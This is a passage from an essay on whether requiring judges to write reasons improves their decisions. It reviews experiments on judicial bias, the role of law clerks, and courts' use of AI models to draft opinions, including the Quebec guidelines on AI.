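A judge who drafts an opinion usually has to argue for one side. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, tested an instruction to write reasons for both sides. They sent a questionnaire to all 667 professional judges in Sweden's municipal courts and, through the courts' chief judges, to 738 lay judges. Lay judges have no legal training, and regional parliaments elect them for four years. Four of them usually sit with one professional judge, and each has a vote.

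The case was an assault outside a cinema in Malmö. The defendant claimed self-defence, and one of the witnesses, Tony T, had recently served two years for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. The judges had to rate how far this conviction counted against Tony T's credibility, on a four-step scale from not at all to strongly. Like Liu's reasons-first judges, those in the experimental group had to write before they answered. They wrote down why the conviction would affect his credibility and why it would not.

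The instruction to give reasons made little difference among the 239 professional judges. Without it, 76 percent said the conviction did not matter, and with it 79 percent did. Seven of the 143 judges in the control group thought the conviction counted clearly or strongly against him, while none of the 96 who wrote reasons did. The 372 lay judges gave the conviction more weight to begin with, and the share who dismissed it was 63 percent without the instruction and 61 percent with it, the opposite of the intended effect. Zenker and colleagues put the probability that giving reasons reduced the weight of the conviction at 87 percent for professional judges and 38 percent for lay judges, and they call even the higher figure weak evidence. They calculate that a study would need almost 13 million participants to reliably detect so small an overall effect.

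The Tony T case may have been a poor test of whether writing reasons reduces bias, because few of the judges showed much bias to begin with. A more serious problem is that participants were free to ignore the questionnaire, and far fewer judges returned the version that required writing. Zenker and colleagues also excluded people who were told to give reasons but wrote none. These losses undermine the random assignment, because the writing group was missing the judges who were too busy or unwilling to write, and nobody knows how they would have answered. Zenker and colleagues suggest that senior judges, who have less time, might be among the missing.

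The researchers also did not decide beforehand what the right answer was. They would have taken a clear difference between the groups as the sign of bias, and they counted giving the conviction less weight as an improvement. But it isn't obviously a mistake to trust a recently released arms trafficker a little less than other witnesses. If the writing group's answers had shifted more, we would know that giving reasons changed the judges' answers, but not whether it improved them.

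### When the rule and fairness pull apart

Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, studied cases in which people are bound to disagree about what counts as a better decision. They ran four pre-registered experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not pick a flattering comparison afterwards. They call a case hard when the formal legal rule and fairness in the particular situation support different outcomes, and easy when there is no such conflict. Lawyers often call a case hard because the law is unclear, but in Katz and Zamir's hard cases the rule is clear and seems unjust. The invented tenant who filed one day late after a night in hospital had a hard case in this sense.

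On a research page called *Judicial Decision Making*, Katz reports that judges who had to justify their decisions in writing kept closer to formal legal norms and relied less on their own sense of equity. Katz doesn't give the size of the effect there. The experiment tested the effect of giving reasons at all, so the result doesn't depend on whether they were written before or after the decision. Someone who knows that reasons are due can pick the outcome that will be easier to defend, even if the writing comes later.

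Katz and Zamir also studied how one ruling affects the next. In some conditions, participants were given a precedent in which a court had departed from the rule in a hard case, and then decided an easy one. It is as if a court had excused the tenant in hospital and now faced a tenant who simply forgot the date. If the exception spreads to the second tenant, bending a rule once does more harm than it seems to. In other conditions, the precedent applied the rule in an easy case, like that of the forgetful tenant, and participants then decided a hard one, like that of the tenant in hospital.

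In both arrangements, Katz and Zamir tested whether giving reasons changed the influence of the earlier case. It could plausibly strengthen or weaken that influence. A precedent is a ready-made reason, so people who have to write one may use it. But comparing the two cases in writing may also make them notice that a hospital stay is different from a lapse of memory. Katz and Zamir (2026) report in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* that precedents and required reasons had little effect on language models, in contrast to humans, so precedents do matter to people in such experiments.

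The shift towards the rule is a clear example of constraint. Whether it is an improvement depends on what judges should do. On one view, it is the discipline Frank and Wald hoped for, because the legislature made the rule and a judge who relaxes it for a litigant with a moving story treats litigants with less moving stories worse. Liu takes this side in the motorcycle case, describing full compensation as the law-abiding decision and sympathy for the father as an impulse to control. Katz partly agrees. In another study on the same research page, *Judicial Decision Making*, Katz found that sympathy for litigants unconsciously affected how judges read the law, and that telling them to follow the plain meaning of the text reduced this bias.

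On the other view the shift is a kind of rigidity. Legislatures cannot foresee every case when they write general rules, and courts have long had some power to soften a rule that produces a bad result. But evicting a tenant is much easier to explain than sparing him, because the judge can quote the statute instead of justifying an exception that other tenants will also claim. Requiring reasons may therefore make judges likelier to order an eviction, even where an exception is right.

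I think the disagreement turns mostly on whether the law permits the judge to consider the fact that writing pushes aside.

The bribe in the self-defence case is easy to classify as irrelevant, since hardly anyone would defend a longer sentence because of it. A poor man's rush to the hospital is harder to classify. Liu treats it as an emotional distraction, but it could count as equity in Katz and Zamir's terms.

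The kind of decision Liu considers deliberate also varies from case to case. In another experiment, judges considered the case of a businessman whom kidnappers had forced to kill an innocent person to save himself and his nephew. Adding a technical legal term to the arguments raised the share of judges who acquitted him from 31 to 56 percent. Liu counted leniency as the more thoughtful result because two people had survived, although the law was unsettled. Liu concedes that the added wording may simply have strengthened the argument for acquittal.

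The best evidence that giving reasons improves decisions is therefore the corrupt official experiment, where the supposedly irrelevant fact really was irrelevant, but its key comparison was only marginally significant. The evidence that giving reasons constrains judges is broader. It is also more interesting because *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review, notes that the few experiments directly testing how strongly law affects judges' decisions find a puzzlingly weak effect. If giving reasons strengthens that effect, it matters even to people who dislike some of the results.

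The same review argues that only fairly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges, are likely to apply to real courts, because lay people behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. The Swedish lay judges are a mild example of this difference. Liu's participants were real judges, but they read a short summary, had no colleagues to persuade, and knew that no one would go to prison or lose money.

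### An appeal board that stopped explaining itself

When a rule adds or removes written reasons, researchers can study the effect on cases with real stakes. The best-known American example is the Board of Immigration Appeals, a Justice Department body that reviews immigration judges' decisions. In 2002 the department greatly expanded the use of orders in which a single Board member upheld a decision in a line or two, without giving reasons. Immigrants then won a smaller share of their appeals. If nothing else had changed, this would be good evidence that having to write reasons had protected some of them.

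The same reform also made review by one member, instead of three, the normal procedure, so members usually decided alone as well as without a duty to explain. It told the Board to accept an immigration judge's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong, which alone would have lowered the success rate. It also cut the Board from 23 positions to 11, and critics said the members who lost their places were among those who sided most often with immigrants. Meanwhile, the Board was trying to clear a backlog of tens of thousands of cases.

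The reform was also one-sided, because a member could uphold a deportation order without an opinion but could not overturn one that way. For a member with a long list of cases, upholding the order was always quicker. Immigrants could have lost more often for that reason alone, even if writing opinions never exposed a bad argument. The justices of the early 1930s who joined a majority to avoid writing a dissent responded to a similar incentive.

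Comparing the Board's one-line orders with its longer decisions doesn't solve the problem, because members were supposed to use the short form for appeals that raised no substantial question. The immigration judge had also already given reasons, and the Board's order made that decision final. So the Board's experience is at best evidence about removing a second set of reasons.

A court that decides many cases in summary orders, as the Third Circuit did, could produce better evidence without depriving anyone of an explanation. It could record the judges' votes, draw a small random sample of those cases, and have the judges write full opinions in them before issuing any ruling. The share of votes that changed would show how often the judges had been wrongly confident, or at least how often they could not defend the result in writing. To separate the effect of writing from the effect of extra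 time, the court would need a second sample in which the judges spent as long on each case but wrote nothing.

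## When written reasons harden or hide a decision

Even a well-run trial of that kind would count only the votes that changed. It would miss a judge who began with a slight preference and became certain of it while writing the opinion. It would also miss a judge whose opinion cited three precedents for a vote that really came from dislike of the defendant. And some judges might have decided better if they had not tried to explain themselves.

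### How the arguments fall into line

Dan Simon, a professor of law and psychology, argues that judges reason in two directions at once. They move from arguments to a conclusion, as their opinions describe. But once a conclusion starts to look likely, it also makes the arguments for it seem stronger and the arguments against it seem weaker, until the judge's view of the case is coherent. Simon calls this a coherence shift. A judge may start with six points that favour different sides and end up thinking that nearly all of them favour the same side, without any new evidence.

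Simon and the psychologist Keith Holyoak tested the idea in experiments published in 1999. University students read about a software company that collapsed after an investor posted a damaging message about it on an electronic bulletin board. The company sued him. The case raised several largely unrelated questions, such as whether the message had caused the collapse and whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. The students rated arguments on these questions before they knew there was a case to decide, and again after acting as the judge.

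At first, students' views on one question did little to predict their views on the next. Afterwards, those who found for the company thought it had the better of most of the arguments, and those who found for the investor thought the investor did. Both groups were confident, although the case had divided them. Their views began to shift before they gave a verdict, and they seemed not to notice.

Some of this is reasonable, since a judge who becomes convinced on one point may have good reason to rethink a related one. But the investor's motives have no bearing on whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper. When Simon and Holyoak changed a single fact about the dispute, students' views also shifted on questions unrelated to that fact.

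In later experiments, Simon and his colleagues found a similar shift among people asked only to memorise the case or to wait for more information. So a judge's view of the arguments may start to favour one side while she is still reading the briefs. By the time she drafts the opinion, the other side's best point may look weaker to her than it did at first, without her remembering that she once found it difficult.

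Drafting can then strengthen a judge's belief in the conclusion further, because people who argue for a side tend to come to believe in it. *Moral Character Judgments and Motivated Cognition in Legal Reasoning* (Strohmaier and de Jong, 2023) reviews experiments by Melnikoff and Strohminger in which playing a prosecutor or a defence lawyer changed what participants believed about the case. This happened even when the researchers gave participants a motive to be accurate, and even when the participants were professional lawyers, who are trained to keep an objective view of a client's chances. A judge who writes for the court already agrees with the side she is defending, so she has less reason than a lawyer to guard against this effect.

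This makes a smooth draft weak evidence that the vote was right. Suppose that judges cast 1,000 first votes, of which 900 are sound, and that drafting stalls for 5 percent of the sound votes and 15 percent of the unsound ones. Then 940 opinions are drafted smoothly, and 85 of them defend an unsound vote. A judge whose draft went well therefore has a 9 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 percent before she started. Getting stuck is stronger evidence of a mistake, because 15 of the 60 stalled votes, or 25 percent, were unsound, though most were still right. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever most bad votes are easy to write up.

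Coherence may also explain why judges sometimes abandon a vote all at once. If a judge's arguments support one another, losing one can weaken the others. Once the judge in the invented eviction case had to drop the phone call, she might have found the tenant's illness less moving too, although nothing about the illness had changed. Kennedy's remark that his draft in the graduation prayer case "looked quite wrong" would fit this kind of change because he condemned the whole draft, but he might have written the same thing about a single bad step.

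### What judges leave out

A judge whose views have hardened can still write a sincere opinion, because she believes the arguments in it. An opinion may also omit what influenced the judge's decision. The evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers change one fact, see whether the decisions change, and then look for that fact in the written reasons.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. They varied a precedent, which was not decisive either way, and the defendant's personal characteristics, which were legally irrelevant. Law professors they surveyed expected the precedent to matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The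 judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but not the defendant's attitude.

Liu and colleagues gave the same case to 48 Chinese judges in 2016. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes because he had supported an army he knew was committing them. The only question on appeal was whether the aid had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Each judge had up to 50 minutes with two short briefs, the agreed facts, the statute, the trial judgment and one precedent. Software recorded which documents the judges opened and for how long.

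The researchers assigned one of three precedents at random. One weakly favoured the defendant and one weakly favoured the prosecution. The third was the real tribunal's decision to overturn the real general's conviction, with the names and the army changed, so it was nearly identical to the judges' case.

| Precedent | Judges who upheld the conviction |
|---|---|
| Weakly against the defendant | 18 of 21 (86%) |
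| Weakly for the defendant | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Strongly for the defendant | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The judges spent an average of about three minutes on the precedent and less than one on the statute, and 68 percent opened the precedent first. Yet only 14 of the 48 (29 percent) mentioned it in their reasons, and six of those did so to reject it. When Liu and colleagues removed those 14 judges from the analysis, the differences between the precedents stayed about the same. The strong precedent had therefore influenced judges who never mentioned it.

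China's ban on citing earlier decisions would explain why the Chinese judges did not mention precedents. The American judges generally discussed the precedent, and often said they were following it, although it had not measurably affected their decisions. In both countries, the judges' reasons seem to have followed local custom about what a judge may cite, whatever had produced the decision. The results don't show that precedent influences Chinese judges more than American ones, because the American experiment used only a weak precedent, and weak precedents made no difference in China either.

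Sympathy for a defendant is harder to excuse as an influence than a forbidden precedent, because no legal system wants it to decide appeals. It also affected the Chinese judges, though less clearly than the precedent did. They upheld the conviction in 20 of 23 cases when the defendant was unsympathetic and in 16 of 25 when the defendant was sympathetic, a gap that chance would produce about one time in ten.

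A judge who wants to favour one side can't say so in the opinion and has to justify the result with law. In one case that Liu and Li gave to judges, a landlord handed over a property late, and the judges awarded the tenant more compensation when they had read that the landlord was a person of poor character. Across the experiments, judges with a biased preference interpreted vague standards and legal concepts to suit the result and adjusted whether a rule applied. These judges also found or denied that one event had caused another or that a loss was foreseeable, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

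Each of these steps is an ordinary part of judging, so none of them looks suspicious in a single opinion. Suppose a landlord's delay forced a tenant to pay for a hotel. A judge could honestly decide that the bill was a foreseeable result of the delay. The bias becomes visible only when other judges, given the same hotel bill but a more likeable landlord, tend to decide that it was not. Real cases don't allow this comparison because each has only one landlord. Liu and Li conclude that their results cast doubt on whether careful written reasoning guarantees that judges are open about their decisions.

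Lawyers behave similarly. Katz's 2026 article *Reducing Sympathy Bias* analysed answers from 329 legal practitioners in Israel, 18 of whom had served as judges. They interpreted four ambiguous rules and briefly explained each answer. One rule compensated airline passengers if the "commencement of flight" was at least eight hours late. The plane pushed back from the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. In one version, the crew's negligence caused the delay, and the passenger rarely complained and had suffered real inconvenience. In the other, bad weather caused the delay, and the passenger had suffered little but often filed complaints to get money.

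The practitioners favoured the more sympathetic passenger, although the rule applied regardless of fault and harm. Only 14 of the 329 gave those facts as a reason. Sympathy also affected their answers about a littering rule, but not clearly in the other two cases. Katz thinks most were unaware of the influence, but concedes that some may have known about it and kept it out of their explanations. Their written reasons would look the same whether or not they knew.

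### Judgments that are hard to put into words

Oldfather raises a different worry, that an unexplained decision may sometimes be better than an explained one. He relies on an effect that the psychologist Jonathan Schooler calls verbal overshadowing. When people describe something that is hard to describe, they concentrate on the parts that are easy to put into words and lose sight of the rest. A witness can say that a man had a thin nose and grey eyes, for example, but people recognise faces largely by how the features fit together, which few can describe. In Schooler's experiments, people who had described a face were worse at picking it out afterwards.

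Schooler found similar effects in other studies. In one puzzle, a prisoner escapes from a tower with a rope half as long as he needs by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. The solution is that he unravelled the rope lengthwise. People who had to report their thoughts while working on such puzzles solved fewer of them, though their performance on logic problems did not change. People who analysed their opinions of strawberry jams agreed less with experts.

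Oldfather also discusses two studies that are closer to legal work. The psychologist Winston Sieck, who had found that writing protects people against framing, and his colleagues asked people to judge how alike two stories were. Those who had to justify their answers in writing gave more weight to surface similarities and less to the underlying structure. Judges make comparisons like this whenever they apply a precedent. For example, two eviction cases may both involve a tenant's hospital stay, but what matters is whether the tenant still had time to act after leaving the hospital.

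Oldfather thinks writing can harm judicial decisions that depend on weighing many particulars, though he does not think it harms most decisions. A trial judge may have to decide whether the risk that a piece of evidence will prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof, or whether fairness calls for an emergency order. Such a judgment may rest on how the whole trial has gone. If the judge has to explain it in detail, she may settle on the factors that sound most like reasons and let them change the decision. She will probably also feel surer of it, and later courts will follow reasons that were not the best ones.

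Frank's opinion in *Forness* seems to point the other way, but the two positions are compatible for some errors, such as missing testimony, which writing can reveal. It is much harder to write down a judge's sense, after watching a witness for an hour, that she was lying. Oldfather would worry about losing that impression, while Frank might reply that it is the kind of impression that ought to be tested.

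The psychology experiments don't settle whether having to give reasons improves judges' decisions. In a face experiment, the researchers know who was in the video, so they can show that describing him led people to pick the wrong man. Judges' impressions of most witnesses can't be checked this way. A judge who can't explain a strong feeling about a defendant may be drawing on twenty years of trials or reacting to his accent, and having to give reasons discourages her from relying on the feeling in either case.

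The research has also had mixed results since Oldfather wrote. In 2014, Alogna and colleagues published two large sets of replications of the original face experiment, each involving more than twenty laboratories. In the original, people who described the robber after watching a video of a bank robbery were 25 percentage points less likely to identify him in a line-up than those who did not. When participants in the replications wrote the description straight after the video, the difference was only 4 points. When they wrote it twenty minutes later, shortly before the line-up, it was 16 points. So the effect on faces is real but depends heavily on timing. The replications did not cover jams, puzzles or analogies.

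The second line of research that Oldfather used has held up less well. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues proposed that people make better complex choices, such as which house to buy, if they take in the information and then think about something else before deciding. They argued that conscious thought can handle only a few features at a time, while unconscious thought can weigh them all. In 2015 Nieuwenstein and colleagues tried to reproduce the advantage with 399 participants and found none. They also reviewed the earlier studies and found that the positive results came from small samples, which are more likely to produce flukes.

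Oldfather did not overstate the case at the time. He described the theory as being at an early stage and the research on written justification as exceptionally thin. The remaining support is a plausible concern about judgments that resemble face recognition, plus the two analogy studies. Nobody seems to have shown that a real judge made a worse ruling on evidence because she had to write about it. Oldfather also notes that expertise may reduce the harm, and that a judge could list the factors she considered without trying to explain precisely how she balanced them. Such a list would distort the decision less, but it would also constrain it less, because almost any result is compatible with a list.

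### Blocked outcomes and well-covered ones

These findings can be consistent with the corrupt official experiment, in which Liu found that writing reasons first made judges less biased. Liu compared the decisions of judges who wrote first with those of judges who didn't, whereas Spamann, Klöhn and Katz compared decisions with the reasons people gave for them. A reason requirement can prevent some biased decisions without making the remaining opinions honest.

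The psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose 1990 article on motivated reasoning shaped much of this research, explained how both can happen. She argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that would persuade a neutral observer. Otherwise they give it up. When they do find such a justification, they believe they have been objective.

Suppose dislike of a defendant would sway 20 of 100 judges if they didn't have to explain their decisions. When they have to write reasons first, 12 of the 20 find no respectable ground for the decision they want and decide the other way, while the other eight find one. The requirement has cut biased decisions by more than half, but the eight that remain come with opinions that cite only the law. Someone who read all 100 opinions looking for bias might find none and wrongly conclude that the judges had never been biased or that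 the requirement had prevented every biased decision.

The split between the 12 and the eight seems to depend first on when judges write. Liu's judges wrote before deciding. Katz's practitioners answered and then explained, and the Chinese judges in the precedent experiment ticked a box for the verdict and typed a few brief points below it. They could have changed the verdict before submitting the page, but such short notes are not much of a test. If Simon is right that the arguments start to line up during the reading, even writing before voting may come too late to avoid the effect altogether. But in the face replications, describing a face did the most harm when people did it shortly before choosing. Writing first may therefore be best for decisions that depend on stated rules and riskier for those that depend on an overall impression.

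The law also has to be definite enough to rule something out, as the strict eviction deadline was and the "good cause" version was not. Open-ended exceptions can weaken even a strict rule. Strohmaier and de Jong describe an experiment using a case in which police found drugs during an illegal search. American courts normally exclude such evidence but admit it if the police would inevitably have found it lawfully. Participants believed more strongly that the evidence was admissible if the defendant had been selling heroin to high school students than if he had been selling marijuana to terminally ill cancer patients. They justified this with the inevitable discovery exception, although the type of drug does not affect whether the police would have found it.

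Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had 61 federal judges decide a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that a precise rule constrained them more than a loose standard. But the judges also showed no sign of being swayed by sympathy, so there was little bias for the rule to restrain.

Katz's instruction to follow the plain meaning of the text did more to limit the effect of sympathy. In the two cases where sympathy had an effect, it produced a gap of about 9 percentage points among practitioners given that instruction, compared with 25 points among those told to focus on the legislature's intention and 28 among those told to focus on good policy. Yet participants did not rate the text as a clearer guide than intention or policy. Katz suggests that the instruction worked by narrowing their attention. If so, limiting what a judge may consider helps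 even when the remaining considerations do not settle the answer.

Finally, it matters how badly the judge wants the result. Strohmaier and de Jong describe a study by Sood and Darley, who told participants about a man who went naked to a supermarket. In earlier tests, people had considered this harmless but had wanted to make it a crime anyway. Sood and Darley told half of the participants that the state may punish an act only if it harms others. Those participants wanted to criminalise the act as much as the others did, and they reported that the man had done more harm.

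Those participants were not judges, and judges can differ sharply from other people. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which sympathy rather than the law predicted the decisions of 31 federal judges, while the reverse was true of 91 students at elite law schools. This difference is not reassuring, because legal experience did not make the judges less susceptible to sympathy than the students.

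In the Chinese precedent experiment, ten judges had the strong precedent for the defendant. Six of them were judging the sympathetic general, and only one upheld his conviction. The other four were judging the unsympathetic general, and three upheld his. Ten judges are far too few to prove anything, but this is the pattern one would expect if judges find a precedent more persuasive when they do not mind the outcome it supports.

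The Supreme Court's papers fit this idea. Blackmun, who changed sides in *Garcia*, had long been uneasy about the position he gave up. Murphy had no such doubts about the result he wanted in *Prince*, and he wrote his dissent despite knowing how little in the record supported it.

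## When a clerk or an AI model drafts the opinion

Judges who describe an opinion that won't write usually have in mind one person who votes and then struggles with the draft. In many American courts, two people now divide this work. The judge votes and tells a law clerk the result and the rough reasons for it. The clerk, usually a recent law graduate, researches the case and writes the opinion, and the judge edits it. A few judges have begun to have an AI model write the draft instead.

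### The judge as editor

*Law Clerks* (Dane, 2020) describes chambers where clerks draft nearly every opinion and others where they only research, advise and fill in footnotes. Some judges rework a clerk's draft heavily and others barely change it. Dane, a law professor who once clerked for Justice William Brennan, wrote in a recollection of him, "We usually drafted his opinions, and he made few changes," but left that sentence out of the published version. Lawyers know that clerks draft opinions, but former clerks tend to say only that they "worked on" a case.

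Since clerks are discreet, researchers have looked for traces of them in the prose. In *Judicial Ghostwriting* (2011), Jeffrey Rosenthal and Albert Yoon counted common words such as "the" and "of" in Supreme Court opinions. Writers unconsciously use these words in fairly steady proportions, so opinions by one person should resemble one another. With few exceptions, the styles of the justices then sitting varied much more than their predecessors' had, both within a year and from one year to the next. A changing group of ghostwriters would produce this pattern. But the method measures only wording, so it can't distinguish a judge who dictates the whole argument and lets a clerk word it from one who leaves everything to the clerk.

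The older vote counts are a limited guide to judges today, because the justices of the early 1930s, whose switches Cushman counted, mostly wrote their own opinions. If authors now change sides less often, their first votes may have improved, or they may no longer be the ones who find out that a draft doesn't work.

Posner wants judges to write for themselves again. He distinguishes judges who write from judges who manage, and believes most are now managers. In the most elaborate arrangement, named after Judge Edward Becker, a senior clerk assigns drafts to junior clerks and edits their work before the judge sees it. Lawyers who have spent years supervising junior colleagues find this natural when they join the bench. Posner thinks they don't realise what they are giving up, because whoever writes the first draft controls the final text more than its editor notices.

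Posner also rejects the excuse that judges are too busy. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said she would have liked to write all her opinions herself but didn't have time. Posner counted 75 opinions by her over five terms, or 15 a year, and allowed four hours for each first draft. That comes to 60 hours, or 3 percent of a 2,000-hour working year. Four hours seems optimistic for anyone but a practised writer like Posner, and it leaves the author little time to change their mind. But even at 20 hours a draft, Ginsburg would have needed only 15 percent of her working year, and she already spent some of that time editing. Lack of time is a much better excuse for a trial judge with hundreds of cases and no team of clerks.

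### What a clerk can report

A judge who delegates the writing can still learn that an opinion won't write, because the clerk may get stuck and say so, as Blackmun's clerk did in *Garcia*. Alex Kozinski, a former federal appeals judge, argued that clerks keep judges honest because the judge has to give them reasons for the result, and any good clerk will object to bad ones.

Posner doubts that many clerks tell the judge when an opinion won't write. They are much younger than the judge, and some judges, including Kozinski, have fired clerks. A clerk who advised the judge before the argument and then finds a problem while drafting can either admit having missed it or hide it. Posner expects some to hide it, especially if they think their job is to write a brief for the side the judge has chosen.

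Some evidence suggests that clerks influence votes. In *Legal Rasputins?* (2019), Adam Bonica and colleagues used clerks' political donations to estimate their views. They found that a justice would cast about 4 percent more conservative votes in a term with his or her most conservative clerks than in a term with the most liberal ones, and that the effect was larger in closely divided cases. The study can't show whether clerks changed votes through their drafts or in conversation, or whether they had better arguments or merely different politics.

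The judge also reads the draft, and may be better than its author at noticing gaps. In the invented eviction case, a clerk who has spent a week on the tenant's appeal may have stopped wondering whether anyone testified about the phone call. A judge reading the draft for the first time could ask which page of the record contains that testimony.

But the judge sees only the arguments the clerk kept. Suppose the clerk first tried to show that the tenant's answer was on time, but the statute's definition of "receipt" ruled that out. The clerk then tried a second ground, found that the car crash precedent ruled it out too, and settled on a third. The clerk now knows that the tenant's case is weaker than it looked at conference. The judge, who reads a competent opinion resting on the third ground, doesn't know this unless the clerk mentions it.

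The clerk's choice of legal ground may also determine parts of the court's decision other than who wins. Dane quotes Todd Peppers, who warns in his history of Supreme Court clerks that the clerk often chooses between, for example, a narrow jurisdictional ruling and a complicated legal test.

The most direct evidence on delegation is Liu's finding that delegating the writing of reasons reinforced judges' bias. A judge who delegates may therefore lose the benefit of writing the reasons, and the finished text may also make the judge's first impression feel better founded than it was.

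### Judges who draft with AI

The best figures on American federal judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey emailed to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025. Of the 112 respondents, just over 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, most often for legal research, and 22 percent used one weekly or daily. Only two judges (1.8 percent) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Two said they used it to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform decisions.

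AI drafting is probably more common now than the survey found. The survey is a year old, most of the judges who received it didn't answer, and some who did may have been reluctant to admit to drafting with AI. Only six appeal judges replied, so we can learn almost nothing from it about appeals courts, where opinions matter most. Judges may also not know how their clerks use AI. One wrote that AI tools were "predominately used by law clerks", and another was not certain whether the clerks used any. A fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, a third permitted it, and about a quarter had no policy.

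An AI draft can reach a judge through a clerk. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey, issued rulings that cited nonexistent cases and contained false quotations. They blamed a clerk and an intern who had used AI, according to Wu's Washington Post story *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. The lawyers in the cases spotted the errors, and the judges corrected their rulings. Two rulings can't show how often judges miss such errors. But anyone could have found these by looking up the cases, and a real case that doesn't quite support the point is harder to spot, so it would be unwise to rely on a judge's reading to catch one.

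Other judges draft with AI openly. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Wu that he sometimes has AI draft rulings in areas of law he knows particularly well. Samantha Jessner, a trial judge in Los Angeles, and Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, also use AI to help with drafting. All three said they decide the case first. Patterson explained that a judge can then "plus up" the draft with relevant facts, further case law and findings. This saves time, but it also means the judge looks for support after deciding the result.

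A court in Shenzhen, in southern China, has made this sequence its standard procedure. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes how the judge makes an initial decision, a language model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last however good the models become, because judges will remain accountable for the result. Zheng (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. The city's system will now spread to courts in dozens more Chinese cities.

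### Who may write the reasons

Quebec's courts, by contrast, have said that generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision had cited case law that did not exist (CFJC Today, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, 2026). The next month the province's Superior Court set aside a labour arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent authorities (Canadian law firm BLG, *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, 2026). The court also objected that the rigid logic of AI doesn't suit decisions that call for discretion (Blake, *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, 2026).

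On August 31 the chief judges of Quebec's courts signed common guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. They advise judges not to use generative AI to draft any part of the reasoning in a decision, assess evidence or decide who wins. Judges may use it to build a chronology from facts they have already identified, or to summarise testimony without interpreting it. They may also use it to polish their own writing, but not a draft judgment. The chief judges call the guidelines recommendations, although in one passage they say that judges must not use AI to formulate reasons.

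The guidelines come with an optional checklist, which covers whether the judge worked out an analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using the tool's text as the starting point for the reasons, and kept a record of that earlier thinking. This is a more demanding version of "decide first", because the judge also has to write the reasons.

The exception for summaries may matter more than it seems. An accurate summary of the eviction trial would include what each witness said, but it normally wouldn't mention that nobody had testified about a phone call. A judge who searched the transcript for the call would discover that. Judge Frank thought that writing findings of fact made trial judges careful for much the same reason, and judges are now trying to delegate findings, among other tasks. One judge wrote in Judicature about wanting to test generative AI on summarising evidence and drafting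 factual findings.

Few other courts have rules this detailed for their own judges. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, reports that more than sixty American judges had issued orders about AI use by lawyers and litigants, but that there were only two judicial ethics opinions on AI as of spring 2025. Several state supreme courts had adopted policies for judges and court staff. In *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, a survey by the magazine Canadian Lawyer, only three courts said they had rules on how law clerks may use AI.

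### A drafter that does not get stuck

A draft with nothing visibly wrong may be a bigger problem than invented citations, which get most of the attention. Failing to write an opinion can expose a bad vote, but a model can nearly always produce something. Asked for an opinion that excuses the tenant's late answer, it might leave out the phone call because the record doesn't support it, rely on the illness, and limit the ruling to "the unusual circumstances of this case". The judge would receive a few clean pages within a minute. A human author might have needed two days to write them, and might have changed sides while writing.

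In the extreme case, a model invents a precedent and continues where a person who couldn't find one would have to stop. The false references in the Quebec arbitration were central to the reasoning, so an arbitrator limited to real sources might have found that the award wouldn't write, but nobody has shown that the result would have been different.

This fault is becoming easier to prevent because legal AI tools now link to the cases they cite. Jaitley and colleagues point out that other errors, such as misstating what a case held, are harder to eliminate. A clerk trying to hide a problem would also use a real precedent that almost fits.

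In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 first votes were unsound, and judges who did their own drafting got stuck on 60 votes, 15 of them unsound. If clerks draft instead, get stuck on the same 60, and tell the judge about two in three, the judge learns of 40 votes, 10 of them unsound. If an AI model drafts and never gets stuck, the judge learns of none. All 100 unsound votes then come with presentable reasons, including the 15 on which a judge would have got stuck. The judge also avoids getting stuck on 45 sound votes that were hard to explain, which some judges would have wrongly abandoned.

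How much is lost when a judge doesn't draft the opinion depends on how often opinions "won't write", and the Supreme Court records suggest that authors seldom change their votes. There may be no loss in open cases, where the judge could have written an opinion for either side. AI drafting removes the check mainly in cases that look easier than they are.

Unfortunately, those may be the cases judges are most willing to delegate. Rodriguez drafts with AI where he feels well versed in the law, which is sensible because he is more likely to notice mistakes there. But a judge who knows an area well has less reason to doubt the first vote. The Third Circuit's one-sentence orders had the same weakness.

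Deciding before the model drafts keeps the model from choosing the winner, but it doesn't guard against the judge's own mistakes. In Liu's motorcycle case, judges who decided before writing their reasons were less likely to follow the law as Liu read it. Rodriguez, Jessner, Patterson and the Shenzhen judges also decide first, and none of them writes the first draft of the reasons. Quebec's guidelines avoid this problem by having the judge do the writing, but that gives up most of the time AI could save.

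### What happens to people who edit

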